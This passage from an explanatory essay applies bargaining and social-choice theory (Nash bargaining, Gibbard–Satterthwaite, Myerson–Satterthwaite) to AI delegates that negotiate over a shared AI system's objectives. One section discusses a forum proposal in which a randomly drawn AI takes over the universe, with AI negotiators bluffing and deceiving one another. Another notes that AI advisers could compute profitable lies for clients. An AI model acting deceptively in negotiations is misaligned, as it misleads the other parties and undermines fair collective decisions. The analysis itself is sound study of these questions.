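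When both people report the same preferences, many divisions are equally good under the Nash formula, so something has to break the tie. In Sobel's game, people submit tie-breaking rules along with their reported preferences. For example, Anna and Ben can both ask for the division in which Anna gets all the water.

There are other equilibria. Sobel's result also covers markets in which nobody may plan to buy more of a good than exists. With that restriction, Anna and Ben are in equilibrium whenever they claim the same weight for land, between 0.6 and 0.9. If both claim 0.75, each has a true utility of 0.60. If both claim 0.9, Anna gets 0.67 and Ben gets 0.50. In all these equilibria Anna has all the water, and the result is efficient despite the false reports, because no exchange could make both of them better off. But Anna's utility can be up to a third higher than under honest reports,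 which leaves Ben worse off.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends the analysis to any number of people who each start with some goods. The proof assumes that they prefer having at least a little of every good to going without one of them, a condition called *interiority*. The equilibria in which everyone reports a linear utility then produce exactly the market outcomes for people's true utilities. This holds for any bargaining rule that, judged by the reported utilities, is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than having no deal. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, found similar equilibria under a rule that rescales everyone's utilities to a common range and adds them up.

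The choice of formula may therefore matter less than its designer hopes. A designer might prefer Nash's formula to Kalai and Smorodinsky's because it seems fairer, but strategic reports can lead to the same market outcomes under either. To change those outcomes, the designer would need a different kind of rule, such as one that makes honest reports optimal.

The main weakness of these results is that they don't explain how people would know enough to reach an equilibrium. Sobel and Kıbrıs study people who do not know one another's preferences. But in an equilibrium each person's claim has to be the best response to the others' claims, and strangers have no obvious way to arrive at matching claims. Anna's claim of 0.95 showed how much harm a wrong guess can do. Gómez adds that Sobel found ordinary equilibria in which people claim non-linear utilities, and nobody has characterised all of these.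 Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can lead to an inefficient outcome, and suggests that a planner could prevent this by accepting only linear reports.

For linear utilities, the damage is limited. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) considers the token market when every buyer lies strategically, and measures welfare by the geometric mean of the buyers' true utilities. In equilibrium, welfare is always at least half its level under honest reports. In the equilibria above, it falls from 0.61 to 0.58 at worst.

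### Bargaining over something shared

Unlike land, a shared AI system's objectives can't be divided, so everyone would have to live with the same ones. In this respect they resemble a *public good*, which everyone consumes in the same amount. Kıbrıs's 2002 paper covers a single public good that people pay for out of their own resources.

Suppose Anna and Ben have $50 each and can spend any of it on a garden that both will use. If they don't agree, there is no garden and each keeps the $50. Anna's utility from keeping m dollars when the garden costs g is m^0.4 × g^0.6, and Ben's is m^0.8 × g^0.2, so Anna cares more about the garden. In one equilibrium, she claims that every dollar spent on it is worth 75 cents to her, and he claims that it is worth 25 cents to him. The bargaining rule never makes anyone pay more than the garden is worth to them according to their own report. Ben will therefore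 pay at most 25 cents of every dollar, and Anna has to pay the other 75. At these shares, each of them would choose a garden costing $40. They build it, and Anna pays $30 and Ben $10.

Economists call this a *Lindahl* outcome, after Erik Lindahl. Each person faces a personal price for the public good, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount of it. The outcome is efficient according to their true utilities. Kıbrıs proves that, for any number of people, every equilibrium in linear claims is a Lindahl outcome if the interiority condition holds, as it does for Anna and Ben.

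Without that condition, lying can prevent a public good from being provided at all. Suppose instead that each dollar spent on the garden is worth 70 cents to each of them, however much they spend. Together they value that dollar of spending at $1.40, so they should build the garden. But if both claim that it is worth only 20 cents, the garden won't be built under the rule. Neither can fix this alone, because either of them would have to pay at least 80 cents for something worth 70. Kıbrıs gives a more general case, in which two people get stuck with no public good although both would benefit from one. Both people lose in these cases, whereas the equilibria in linear claims in the division of land and water only changed who gained.

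This distortion game is the closest to a bargain over shared objectives, but the resemblance is limited. Everyone in the model wants more of the same public good and has money to contribute to it, whereas people who disagree about what an AI should pursue may dislike one another's objectives and may have nothing to compensate each other with.

### Claiming to enjoy risk

All the results so far assume that people may not claim to enjoy risk. Gómez thinks this restriction makes sense if an arbitrator runs the procedure and can reject such claims. If there is no arbitrator, Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about his utility should avoid claiming to enjoy risk.

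Gómez therefore lets two people claim any attitude to risk, while keeping their rankings public. For some pairs of claims, the Nash formula has no well-behaved set of outcomes to choose from. If both people claim to enjoy risk, for instance, their claims imply that each would rather gamble on getting everything than compromise. Gómez assumes a coin toss then decides who gets everything.

In the robot example, Anna's true utility is a square root and Ben's is linear, both rescaled so that all ten hours are worth one. The coin toss is then worth 0.50 to each of them. If Ben claims that his utility is the square of his share, he is claiming that he would rather toss a coin for all ten hours than accept seven for certain. Because the formula guarantees him half his reported utility, any agreement has to give him at least 7.1 hours. Anna's best response is to claim to be cautious enough for the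 formula to produce an agreement. She then receives 2.9 hours, worth 0.54 to her, slightly better than the coin toss. If she had reported her true utility, or claimed to be risk neutral, the coin would have decided.

Neither side has a dominant strategy in this game. Gómez proves that an efficient division can arise in equilibrium if and only if both people like it at least as much as the coin toss. For Anna and Ben, that includes every division that gives her between 2.5 and five hours. The honest outcome, which gives her 3⅓ hours, is inside this range. If both must claim to be cautious or risk neutral, they split the time equally and Anna gets five hours, the most she can get in this range. Who gets the better deal depends on who can commit to a claim first. If Ben can, he gets 7.5 hours and Anna gets 2.5.

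Both sides can also ask for too much. Suppose Anna reports that her utility is the square of her share, and Ben reports that his is the cube of his share. Any agreement would now have to give her at least 7.1 hours and him at least 7.9, which is impossible with ten hours to share. If Anna accepted Ben's minimum, she would get at most 2.1 hours, worth 0.45 to her. Ben would do even worse by accepting hers. Each therefore prefers to let the coin decide, and both get an expected utility of 0.50. The honest division would have given Anna 0.58 and Ben 0.67.

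The coin toss is also a fairly mild outcome for incompatible claims. If the robot went back to the shop instead, Anna and Ben would each rather accept a few minutes a week than let the bargain fail. By Gómez's reasoning, any division of the ten hours could then be an equilibrium.

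## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its versions for lotteries

Both the Nash formula and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reward some false reports. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that in many settings the only strategy-proof rule, meaning one that never rewards lying, is to let one person decide. This holds whenever the rule must pick one of three or more outcomes without using chance and people may rank the outcomes in any order.

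### The theorem and a short proof

Suppose the robot can hold only one program, for cooking, gardening or cleaning. Anna, Ben and their lodger Chloe each submit a ranking of the three. The program with the most first places wins, and a tie goes to cooking. Anna puts cooking first and Ben puts gardening first. Chloe's true order is cleaning, gardening, cooking. If she reports it, the three programs tie and she gets cooking, which she likes least. If she puts gardening first instead, gardening wins. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, introduce strategic voting with an election of the same form.

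A different rule might give Chloe no reason to lie here, but it would fail somewhere else. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states that at least one of three things is true of any rule that selects a single outcome from people's rankings without using chance: somebody can gain by misreporting in at least one situation, one particular person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or the rule never produces more than two outcomes. This holds whether or not people may report ties. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that the two-outcome limit counts only outcomes the rule can produce.

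The proof is short if only Anna and Ben are choosing and neither reports ties. Suppose their rule is strategy-proof and can produce any of the three programs.

If Anna and Ben both rank the same program first, say cleaning, the rule must choose it. Some pair of rankings produces cleaning, because it is a possible outcome. If Anna switches from her ranking in that pair to one with cleaning first, the outcome must stay the same. Otherwise, she would gain by reporting the old ranking if the new one were her true ranking. The same argument applies when Ben then switches to a ranking with cleaning first.

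Now fix Ben's report and consider Anna's *menu*, which is the set of programs she could get by varying her own report. Strategy-proofness means that an honest report always gets her the best program on the menu. Ben's reported favourite is always on it, since she could put that program first too. His incentives restrict the menu in three further ways:

1. The menu depends only on which program Ben puts first. Suppose he puts gardening first, and cooking is on Anna's menu for one order of his other two programs but not for the reverse order. If she ranks cooking first and gardening second, she gets cooking in the first case and gardening in the second. Ben would then gain in the first case by reversing the order.
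2. The menu cannot contain exactly two programs. Suppose it contains gardening, Ben's favourite, and cooking. If Anna ranks cleaning first and cooking second, she gets cooking. If Ben's second choice is cleaning, he would do better to put it first, because they would then agree on it.
3. The menu cannot be full for one favourite of Ben's and contain only his favourite for another. Suppose Anna can have anything when he puts cleaning first, but only gardening when he puts gardening first. If his true order is cleaning, gardening, cooking and she puts cooking first, honesty gets him cooking. Putting gardening first gets him gardening.

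So Anna's menu either always contains every program, which makes her the dictator, or only ever contains Ben's favourite, which makes him the dictator. Longer proofs cover any number of people. The last step of the two-person proof needs a third program, and every step assumes that someone could hold the ranking it uses. Designers can therefore escape the theorem when there are only two programs or when some rankings can be ruled out.

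### Why delegates do not escape it

The theorem applies beyond voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a more general result about games in which people's actions determine the outcome without any use of chance. Apart from trivial cases, no such game guarantees everyone a dominant strategy whatever their utilities are. Bargaining between delegates is one of these games, and so is the whole mechanism in which people report to delegates who then bargain. If that mechanism has three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, then in some situations someone would gain by misreporting to their delegate, however clever the delegates are.

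This is consistent with the earlier argument that nobody has a reason to lie to a loyal and confidential delegate. Suppose Chloe's delegate votes for her. Its information is that Ben will vote for gardening, and that Anna has an 80% chance of voting for cleaning and a 20% chance of voting for cooking. Chloe's utility is 1 for cleaning, 0.5 for gardening and 0 for cooking. If the delegate votes for cleaning, she gets 0.8 on average. If it votes for gardening, she gets 0.5 for certain. A loyal delegate therefore votes for cleaning, and Chloe could not get a better average result by lying to it.

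But if Anna then votes for cooking, the programs tie and Chloe gets nothing. Chloe would have done better to tell her delegate that gardening was her favourite. Honesty was her best choice on average, which is all that the revelation principle usually guarantees. Strategy-proofness would require honesty to be best against the vote that Anna actually cast, and it was not. Conitzer and Walsh draw the same distinction.

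The theorem therefore does not imply that people will lie to loyal delegates. But someone still has to guess what the others will do, and a designer can move that task from clients to their delegates but cannot eliminate it.

### Adding chance and strength of preference

A bargain can end in a lottery, which the original theorem does not cover. Gibbard closed much of this gap in 1977 with a result about rules that use people's rankings, without ties, of a finite number of options to assign each option a probability. Such a rule is strategy-proof if nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

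Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option meets this standard. So does drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them, or tossing a coin to choose between these two methods. Gibbard called all these schemes unattractive, but he proved that every strategy-proof rule is likewise a random mixture of rules under which only one person's ranking matters and rules that can produce only two fixed outcomes.

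If we also require that an option has no chance of winning when everyone ranks some other option above it, then with three or more options only *random dictatorship* remains. Under this rule, each person has a fixed probability of being drawn, and whoever is drawn gets their favourite option. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report does not change anyone's chance of being drawn, and if the liar is drawn, it can only harm her. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, found that rules that use chance more sparingly are either manipulable or dictatorial if they respect unanimous wishes.

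Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, which the Nash formula takes into account. Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that using this information does not help either. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2006), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, give a new proof. They assume that there are at least three options and people judge lotteries by expected utility. Each person may report any utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, with the worst option at 0 and a single favourite at 1. If everyone has the same favourite, the rule must choose it. Under these conditions, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

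To see why, suppose a rule tosses a coin between Anna's favourite program and Ben's, but moves some of the probability to the third program if both rate it highly. Anna's favourite is cleaning, which Ben ranks second. She likes cooking almost as much, but Ben's favourite, gardening, is worth nothing to her. If she reports honestly, cleaning and gardening are equally likely. If she claims that cooking is her favourite and cleaning a close second, cleaning looks like a compromise, so the rule moves some probability to it from gardening. She gives up some chance of cleaning for a chance of cooking, but she likes them almost equally, so she gains overall.

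Her lie works because her first and second choices can be almost equally good. Dutta and colleagues use this fact to construct a rule for two people and three options. If different utilities always differ by at least 0.1, the rule can give a compromise a probability of up to 9% without anyone gaining by lying. It does this only when both people value the compromise at 0.5 or more. As the smallest possible difference shrinks, the rule approaches random dictatorship.

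Another problem arises when the winner of the draw has several equally good favourites, and so no single choice. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker version of strategy-proofness.

### The price of honesty

Random dictatorship can give everyone an equal chance of choosing the outcome, but it ignores compromises. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 people choosing among 1,001 options. Each person has a different favourite, and the one remaining option is everyone's second choice, but random dictatorship never selects it.

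In a small version of this problem, Anna ranks cooking first, cleaning second and gardening last, and Ben has the opposite order. Each values their favourite program at 1, cleaning at 0.9 and their least favourite at 0. A coin toss between their favourites gives each of them 0.5 on average, so both much prefer cleaning. If the coin toss is the disagreement point and both are honest, the Nash formula gives them cleaning.

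Now suppose Anna tells her delegate that cleaning is worth only 0.4 to her, and the delegate passes this on. By her report, cleaning is worse than the coin toss, so the formula has to compensate her with some chance of cooking. If that chance is p, and they get cleaning otherwise, the product of reported gains is

(0.6p − 0.1) × (0.4 − 0.9p).

It is largest when p is about 0.31, where Anna's true utility is 0.93 and Ben's is 0.625. If Ben tells the same lie, no lottery appears to be better for both of them than the coin toss, so the coin decides. The table gives Anna's true utility first and Ben's second.

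| | Ben is honest | Ben claims 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is honest | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.625, 0.93 |
| Anna claims 0.4 | 0.93, 0.625 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each of them would prefer to be the only one lying. If Anna expects Ben to claim 0.4, she gets 0.625 by being honest and only 0.5 by also claiming 0.4. If she knows that he will be honest, her best claim is just above 0.1, which gives her 0.944 and leaves him barely better off than with the coin toss. If she claims less than 0.1, the bargain no longer includes cleaning and she gets only 0.5.

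Changing the bargaining formula would not remove this conflict between honesty and compromise. Gibbard used an example of this kind to prove that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule must make one fixed person the dictator if it never produces a lottery that everybody would exchange for another. In any random dictatorship where more than one person could be drawn, some set of utilities makes a compromise better for everyone than the draw. A designer who rejects a fixed dictator must therefore give up either strategy-proofness or some of these compromises.

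### Negotiating from a random choice of ruler

The January 2010 forum proposal for AI negotiators combines a random dictatorship with bargaining. Each person gets an AI that has their utility function. At a set time, one of these AIs, chosen at random, takes over the universe. Until then, the AIs may negotiate, and they get help enforcing any agreement. If all of them agree on a plan, the result of the draw no longer matters. The proposer considered this fair because everyone starts with equal bargaining power.

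The draw by itself would give people no reason to lie about what they want, but it could be very wasteful, which is why there is a negotiation. Suppose that in the 1,000-person example, each person values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9, and other people's favourites at 0. The draw gives each person 0.001 on average, so agreeing on the second choice would be 900 times better.

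But an AI that can negotiate can also gain from a false account of what its client wants. One commenter on the forum gave the example of someone who ideally wants six units of some good. He could program his AI to want 12, and to settle for six in return for concessions on something else. Another replied that if the AIs cannot read one another's minds, his AI could deceive the others more effectively than he could by deceiving it. This is the case for being honest with a delegate that keeps its client's preferences confidential. The AIs would still have the incentives in the table, and might end up with the random ruler because too many of them had understated how much their clients valued the compromise.

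The draw limits the harm, because under the Nash formula nobody who reports honestly can expect less from an agreement than from the draw. But when everyone alive is in the draw, an equal chance is again very little protection.

### Two ways out

With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof. If the shop offers only cooking and gardening, Chloe cannot make gardening more likely to win by voting for cooking. Majority voting could settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to launch a particular AI system. But somebody has to choose the two options. If people choose them in a preliminary vote, the whole procedure can have three or more outcomes, so the theorem applies to it.

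Gibbard's method of drawing the pair at random avoids this problem, but only by leaving most of the decision to luck. In the 1,000-person example, the shared second choice would beat any rival by 999 votes to one, but it has only a 2 in 1,001 chance of being one of the two options drawn.

The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to rule out some preferences. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe are setting the temperature of their house. Each has an ideal temperature and is less happy the further the house is from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Anna's ideal is 18 degrees, Ben's is 20 and Chloe's is 23. If the rule takes the average of their reports, Chloe can claim an ideal of 31 and get exactly 23. If it takes the median, they get 20, and Chloe can't raise it by misreporting, since any claim above 20 leaves the median at 20 and any claim below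 20 lowers it.

Conitzer and Walsh point out that with an odd number of people, the median also beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The rule requires only each person's ideal, so a delegate could simply pass it on. But designers cannot make people's preferences single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh argue that if designers reject reports that aren't single-peaked, they force people with other preferences to lie.

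The median rule might suit a single question about a shared AI system, such as how much risk it may take. A full set of objectives raises many such questions, and what people want on one may depend on the answer to another. Dutta and colleagues cite their own earlier result that random dictatorship reappears when options vary in two or more dimensions, even if everyone has a single ideal point and well-behaved preferences around it.

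Dividing the robot's hours also restricts which preferences are possible, since Anna and Ben each want as many hours as they can get. A rule that always gives them five hours each is strategy-proof and, if neither of them enjoys risk, efficient. The theorem is therefore a greater obstacle to choosing an AI system's objectives, where any ranking is possible, than to sharing out its working time. Rules that use payments, discussed below, rely on a similar restriction, that everyone prefers more money to less.

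### How often, how much and how easily people can gain

The theorem guarantees only that someone can gain by lying in at least one situation. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe vote on the robot's program under the first-place rule, and each is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. In exactly one-sixth of cases, at least one of them can gain by lying if the other two are honest. This happens only when all three have different favourites, because otherwise at least two share a favourite and their votes make it win.

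A liar's gain can be much smaller than the harm to others. In the compromise example, Anna gains 0.044 from her most profitable lie, while Ben loses almost 0.4.

People may also be unable to work out which lie to tell. Bartholdi and colleagues proposed in 1989 that this difficulty could protect a voting rule. In most of the later work, which Conitzer and Walsh describe, researchers make the manipulator's task easier by assuming that she knows all the other votes, and ask how hard it is to find a vote that makes a given option win. Under the first-place rule, she only has to try voting for that option. But finding such a vote is *NP-hard* under the *single transferable vote*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the voters' next choices. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly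 as the number of options grows.

This protection is weak, because a problem can be NP-hard even if most of its cases are easy. With three options, the manipulator has only six rankings to try. For larger elections, Conitzer and Walsh cite an algorithm for the single transferable vote whose worst-case running time grows by a factor of 1.62 with each extra option. In experiments, the algorithm often found successful lies quickly, even with hundreds of options.

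Capable AI advisers would weaken the defence further. An ordinary voter is unlikely to run a specialised algorithm before filling in a ballot, but an adviser could easily do it for her. The adviser would be useful even if it could not solve the rare hard cases. Conitzer and Walsh mention that some mechanisms that reward lying can do better than any truthful mechanism, provided people cannot compute their best lies. Good advisers would remove that advantage by computing those lies for them.

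Conitzer and Walsh complain that manipulation makes badly informed voters lose influence to well-informed ones. They also complain that false reports conceal how popular an option is. Giving everyone an equally good adviser would address the first complaint but not the second, because an option that nearly everyone likes can still lose if each adviser expects it to have no chance.

Keeping people's reports secret is probably a better defence against misreporting than making a useful lie hard to work out, because even an excellent adviser needs to know roughly what other people will report. In a large group, one person's report seldom changes the outcome, so several people may have to lie together. A company that supplied delegates to millions of people might overcome both obstacles more easily, because it could predict many of the reports from what its own clients had told it and coordinate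 its delegates' moves.

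## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and voluntary agreement

A designer who finds random dictatorship unacceptable can relax two of the conditions that lead to it, requiring only that honesty be best on average and letting people pay one another. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a mechanism can then choose the efficient outcome without outside money. But some people may expect to do worse under it than with no agreement, and will refuse if they are free to. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem generally has no solution even in one of the simplest bargains, in which one person may sell one object to another.

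### The four conditions

Suppose that Chloe, the lodger, owns a bicycle that Ben might buy. Each of them knows what it is worth to them and can only guess what it is worth to the other. An ideal mechanism would meet four conditions:

1. It is efficient, so Ben gets the bicycle whenever he values it more than Chloe does, and otherwise she keeps it.
2. It is Bayesian incentive compatible.
3. It is voluntary. Each of them, already knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well as by refusing to take part.
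4. It needs no subsidy, so Chloe receives only what Ben pays.

No mechanism meets all four conditions if the buyer's and seller's values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. By the revelation principle, the result covers the equilibria of every auction and form of haggling, whether people or delegates do the bargaining.

The overlap matters because it leaves Chloe and Ben unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. If her value were certain to be below $40 and his above $60, a fixed price of $50 would meet all four conditions. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. This exception disappears if all the values in between have even a small chance of occurring.

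### Why honesty costs too much

If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, Ben values the bicycle more than Chloe does half the time, and then by about $33 on average. Efficient trade would therefore produce an average gain of about $17.

Chloe will overstate her value if that can raise the price she receives, and Ben will understate his if that can lower the price he pays. A designer can make honesty the best choice for both by having Ben pay the value Chloe reports and giving Chloe the value Ben reports. If the bicycle is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, he pays 0.4 and she receives 0.6. Each trader receives the whole gain from the trade, 0.2, so an outsider has to supply an extra 0.2. Across all cases, the outsider pays 1/6 on average.

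No other payments can do this for less. Suppose Chloe's value is 0.50 and she pretends that it is 0.51. If trade is efficient, she then sells 49% of the time. She receives as much money as a seller whose value really is 0.51, but each time she sells, she gives up a bicycle worth 0.01 less to her. She is therefore 0.0049 better off on average than that seller, and she will be honest only if honesty brings her at least as much. The same comparison applies at every step from a value of 1, at which she never sells, down to her actual value v. Adding up the steps, Chloe must expect a gain of at least

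(1 − v)²/2.

Over all her possible values, this averages 1/6. By the same argument, Ben must expect at least w²/2 if his value is w, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6. The difference, 1/6, is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient, honest and voluntary trade possible.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also give the smallest subsidy for other distributions. It is the integral of

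F(t) × (1 − G(t))

over the values t that are possible for both traders, where F(t) is the probability that Chloe's value is below t and 1 − G(t) is the probability that Ben's is above it. If both values have the same range, this always equals the entire average gain from efficient trade.

### Splitting the difference

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies bargaining by sealed offers. In the version that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, if Ben's offer is higher than Chloe's, he buys the bicycle at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise, she keeps it.

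If both offered their true values, every worthwhile trade would happen. But if Ben does so and the bicycle is worth 0.4 to Chloe, she does better by asking for more than that. Her expected gain is 0.09 if she asks for 0.4 and 0.12 if she asks for 0.6. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, both shade their offers. Chloe asks for (2/3)v + 1/4 and Ben offers (2/3)w + 1/12, where v is the bicycle's value to her and w is its value to him. If v is 0.4 and w is 0.6, she asks for 0.52 and he offers 0.48, so the deal fails although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited them both.

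They trade only if Ben's value exceeds Chloe's by at least 1/4, so they miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, the ones with the least to gain. The average total gain is 9/64, about 84% of what efficient trade would yield. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that for these values no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can achieve a higher average gain.

A platform that controlled the only channel between Chloe and Ben could leave them much worse off. Myerson and Satterthwaite work out how such a broker would maximise its profit. It offers Chloe a price equal to Ben's reported value minus 1/2 and offers Ben a price equal to Chloe's reported value plus 1/2. The trade goes ahead if both accept.

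| Arrangement | Ben's value must exceed Chloe's by | How often they trade | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy of 1/6 | any amount | 50% | 1/6 |
| Splitting the difference | 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 |
| Profit-maximising broker | 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12, half of it for the broker |

Chloe and Ben both do best by being honest with the broker. So a mechanism can get honest reports from everyone and still waste half of what they could have gained.

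### Delegates inherit the loss

Now suppose that Chloe and Ben each have a loyal and confidential delegate. She truthfully reports a value of 0.4, he truthfully reports 0.6, and their delegates submit the same offers of 0.52 and 0.48. The deal fails, as it would have without delegates. If the delegates only passed on what they were told, Chloe and Ben would shade their reports themselves, with the same result. As Dube points out, delegation adds no new way to extract private information. A loyal delegate can spare its client from having to lie, but both clients still lose what they would have gained from the deal.

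This limits a common hope for AI delegates, that lower transaction costs will lead to efficient agreements. According to an argument that economists trace to Ronald Coase, people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the rights initially. ARIA (2026), a British public research funding agency, claims in a programme thesis that AI is collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. It envisages agents that hold people's private information and represent them faithfully. Shahidi and colleagues also expect such agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. But in the bicycle example, Chloe and Ben lose 16% of the possible gain even with no bargaining costs, because neither knows the other's value.

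The theorem depends on how people value money. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to Chloe however rich she is and whether or not she keeps the bicycle. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) instead assume that people want an object more as they get richer. They show that efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect people's utility too strongly.

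Bargains over several things at once are harder to analyse. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two people who negotiate over two assets, which they call a minimal departure from the classical models. A bargain over everything a powerful AI system might do would depart from those models much further.

### When nobody can refuse

The theorem applies only if people have a right to refuse to take part. They may not have one when someone sets the objectives of a powerful AI system for everyone. A designer who can compel people to take part no longer needs an outside subsidy.

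In the bicycle example, the designer could charge Chloe and Ben 1/12 ($8.33) each in advance to fund the subsidy. Trade would be efficient, and both would do best to be honest. The charges would cover the subsidy only on average, but the payment rule of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, discussed below, balances the budget every time. However, Chloe would expect to lose by taking part if her value is above 0.59, and Ben would if his is below 0.41. For example, if Ben has no use for a bicycle, he would pay $8.33 and get nothing.

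Both would have agreed to this scheme before they knew what the bicycle was worth to them, since each could then expect to gain 1/12 after paying the charge. That kind of consent is much harder to get for an AI system's objectives, because most people already have some idea of what they want from the system.

A bad enough disagreement point has the same effect as compulsion. If refusing made Chloe and Ben each worse off by more than 1/12, both would pay the charge and stay. If everyone dies when the delegates fail to agree, as the forum suggestion has it, hardly anyone would refuse, even with the right to, although their AI lawyers might still bluff about refusing.

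### Starting from equal shares

People can sometimes keep the right to refuse and still reach an efficient agreement if their initial claims are balanced. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) study partners who jointly own something that one of them should take over, such as a divorcing couple with a house. The partners' values are private and come from the same distribution. Cramton and colleagues proved that a mechanism can meet all four conditions if the partners own equal shares, but not if one of them owns everything. For two partners with values uniform on 0–1, the squares of their shares must add up to no more than 2/3, so the larger share can be up to about 79%.

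A sole owner can only sell, so she is always tempted to overstate the asset's value to her. A half-owner does not know whether she will buy or sell. If she overstates her value, she may have to buy out her partner at too high a price, and if she understates it, she may sell too cheaply.

Suppose Chloe and Ben own the bicycle equally. Cramton and colleagues devised a bidding game in which the higher bidder takes the object and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, each person bids half the square of their value. If the bicycle is worth 0.4 to Chloe and 0.6 to Ben, their delegates bid 0.08 and 0.18, and Ben takes the bicycle and pays her 0.10. The bicycle always goes to whoever values it more. Everyone expects to gain by taking part, and the smallest expected gain is 1/24, for a person who values the bicycle at 0.5.

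Chloe can still lose in a particular game. Here she gets 0.10 for a half share worth 0.20 to her. She agreed to play because she expected to gain on average, and she cannot withdraw once she has seen the bids.

The same analysis offers some support for negotiating before a random draw, as in the forum proposal for a random ruler. The US government once proposed to allocate mobile-telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues point out that an applicant's chance of winning is like a share in the licence. Before the draw, the applicants have equal shares and can efficiently settle who should get the licence. Afterwards the winner is the sole owner, and even with resale, the licence will not always reach the firm that values it most.

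Having more people also helps when they are trading objects like bicycles and licences. Cramton and colleagues cite a result by Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite for traders who each want one unit and whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With six traders on each side, the market can realise 99.31% of the possible gains. Having more people has the opposite effect when a decision affects everyone.

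### A veto for everyone

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's agreement. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes. Under very mild conditions, if these values are independent, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient decision.

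Suppose a flood barrier costs $30 per household, and each household is equally likely to value it at $10 or $100. The average value is $55, so a large town should build it. But any household can veto the barrier, and will if it expects to pay more than the barrier is worth to it.

Two households can do this by building the barrier if at least one of them reports a value of $100. If both do, they pay $30 each, and if only one does, it pays $50 and the other pays $10. A household that values the barrier at $100 expects to gain $60 by being honest. If it claims $10 instead, it expects to gain only $45, because half the time the barrier won't be built.

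Even with three households, an efficient scheme runs short of money. The households should build the barrier unless all three value it at $10. Following that rule would cost $78.75 on average, but the scheme can collect at most $60 on average without giving some household a reason to lie or refuse. In a town of a million, a single report almost never affects whether the barrier is built, so a household that values it at $100 can claim to value it at $10 with little risk of losing it. The town therefore can't collect much more than $10 from any household. That would cover only about a third of the cost, so the barrier has almost no chance of being built.

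Whether people overstate or understate their preferences depends on who holds the rights. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) describes a factory that pollutes a town. If the firm has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to cut back, so they understate how much they mind the pollution, and in a large town they fail to raise enough money. If every resident has a right to clean air, the firm has to compensate all of them, so they overstate how much they mind, and in a large town the factory cannot make a profit.

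Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion for people whose preferences and information may be related to those of their neighbours. They consider bargaining procedures that depend on the reported preferences but not on who reported them. As the group grows, such a procedure either leaves the status quo almost unchanged or violates some people's rights.

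Lehrer and Neeman use American oil fields to illustrate the difficulty. A field with several owners is more efficient if they run it as a single unit. Despite general agreement on this, up to 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas still did not fully operate this way in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery of oil in the United States.

An agreement on an AI system's objectives that needed everyone's consent would face this problem on a very large scale. A town can at least bar people who don't pay from its swimming pool, which gives them a reason to admit they value it, but nobody could bar people from a world that a powerful AI system had changed.

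### The cost of removing the veto

The town could instead charge every household $30 and build the barrier. It would not have to ask what anyone wanted, so nobody could gain by lying. But about half the households would lose $20 each, because they would pay $30 for something worth $10 to them. It might be reasonable to impose a loss that small. An AI system's objectives could harm people far more, and money might not make up for it.

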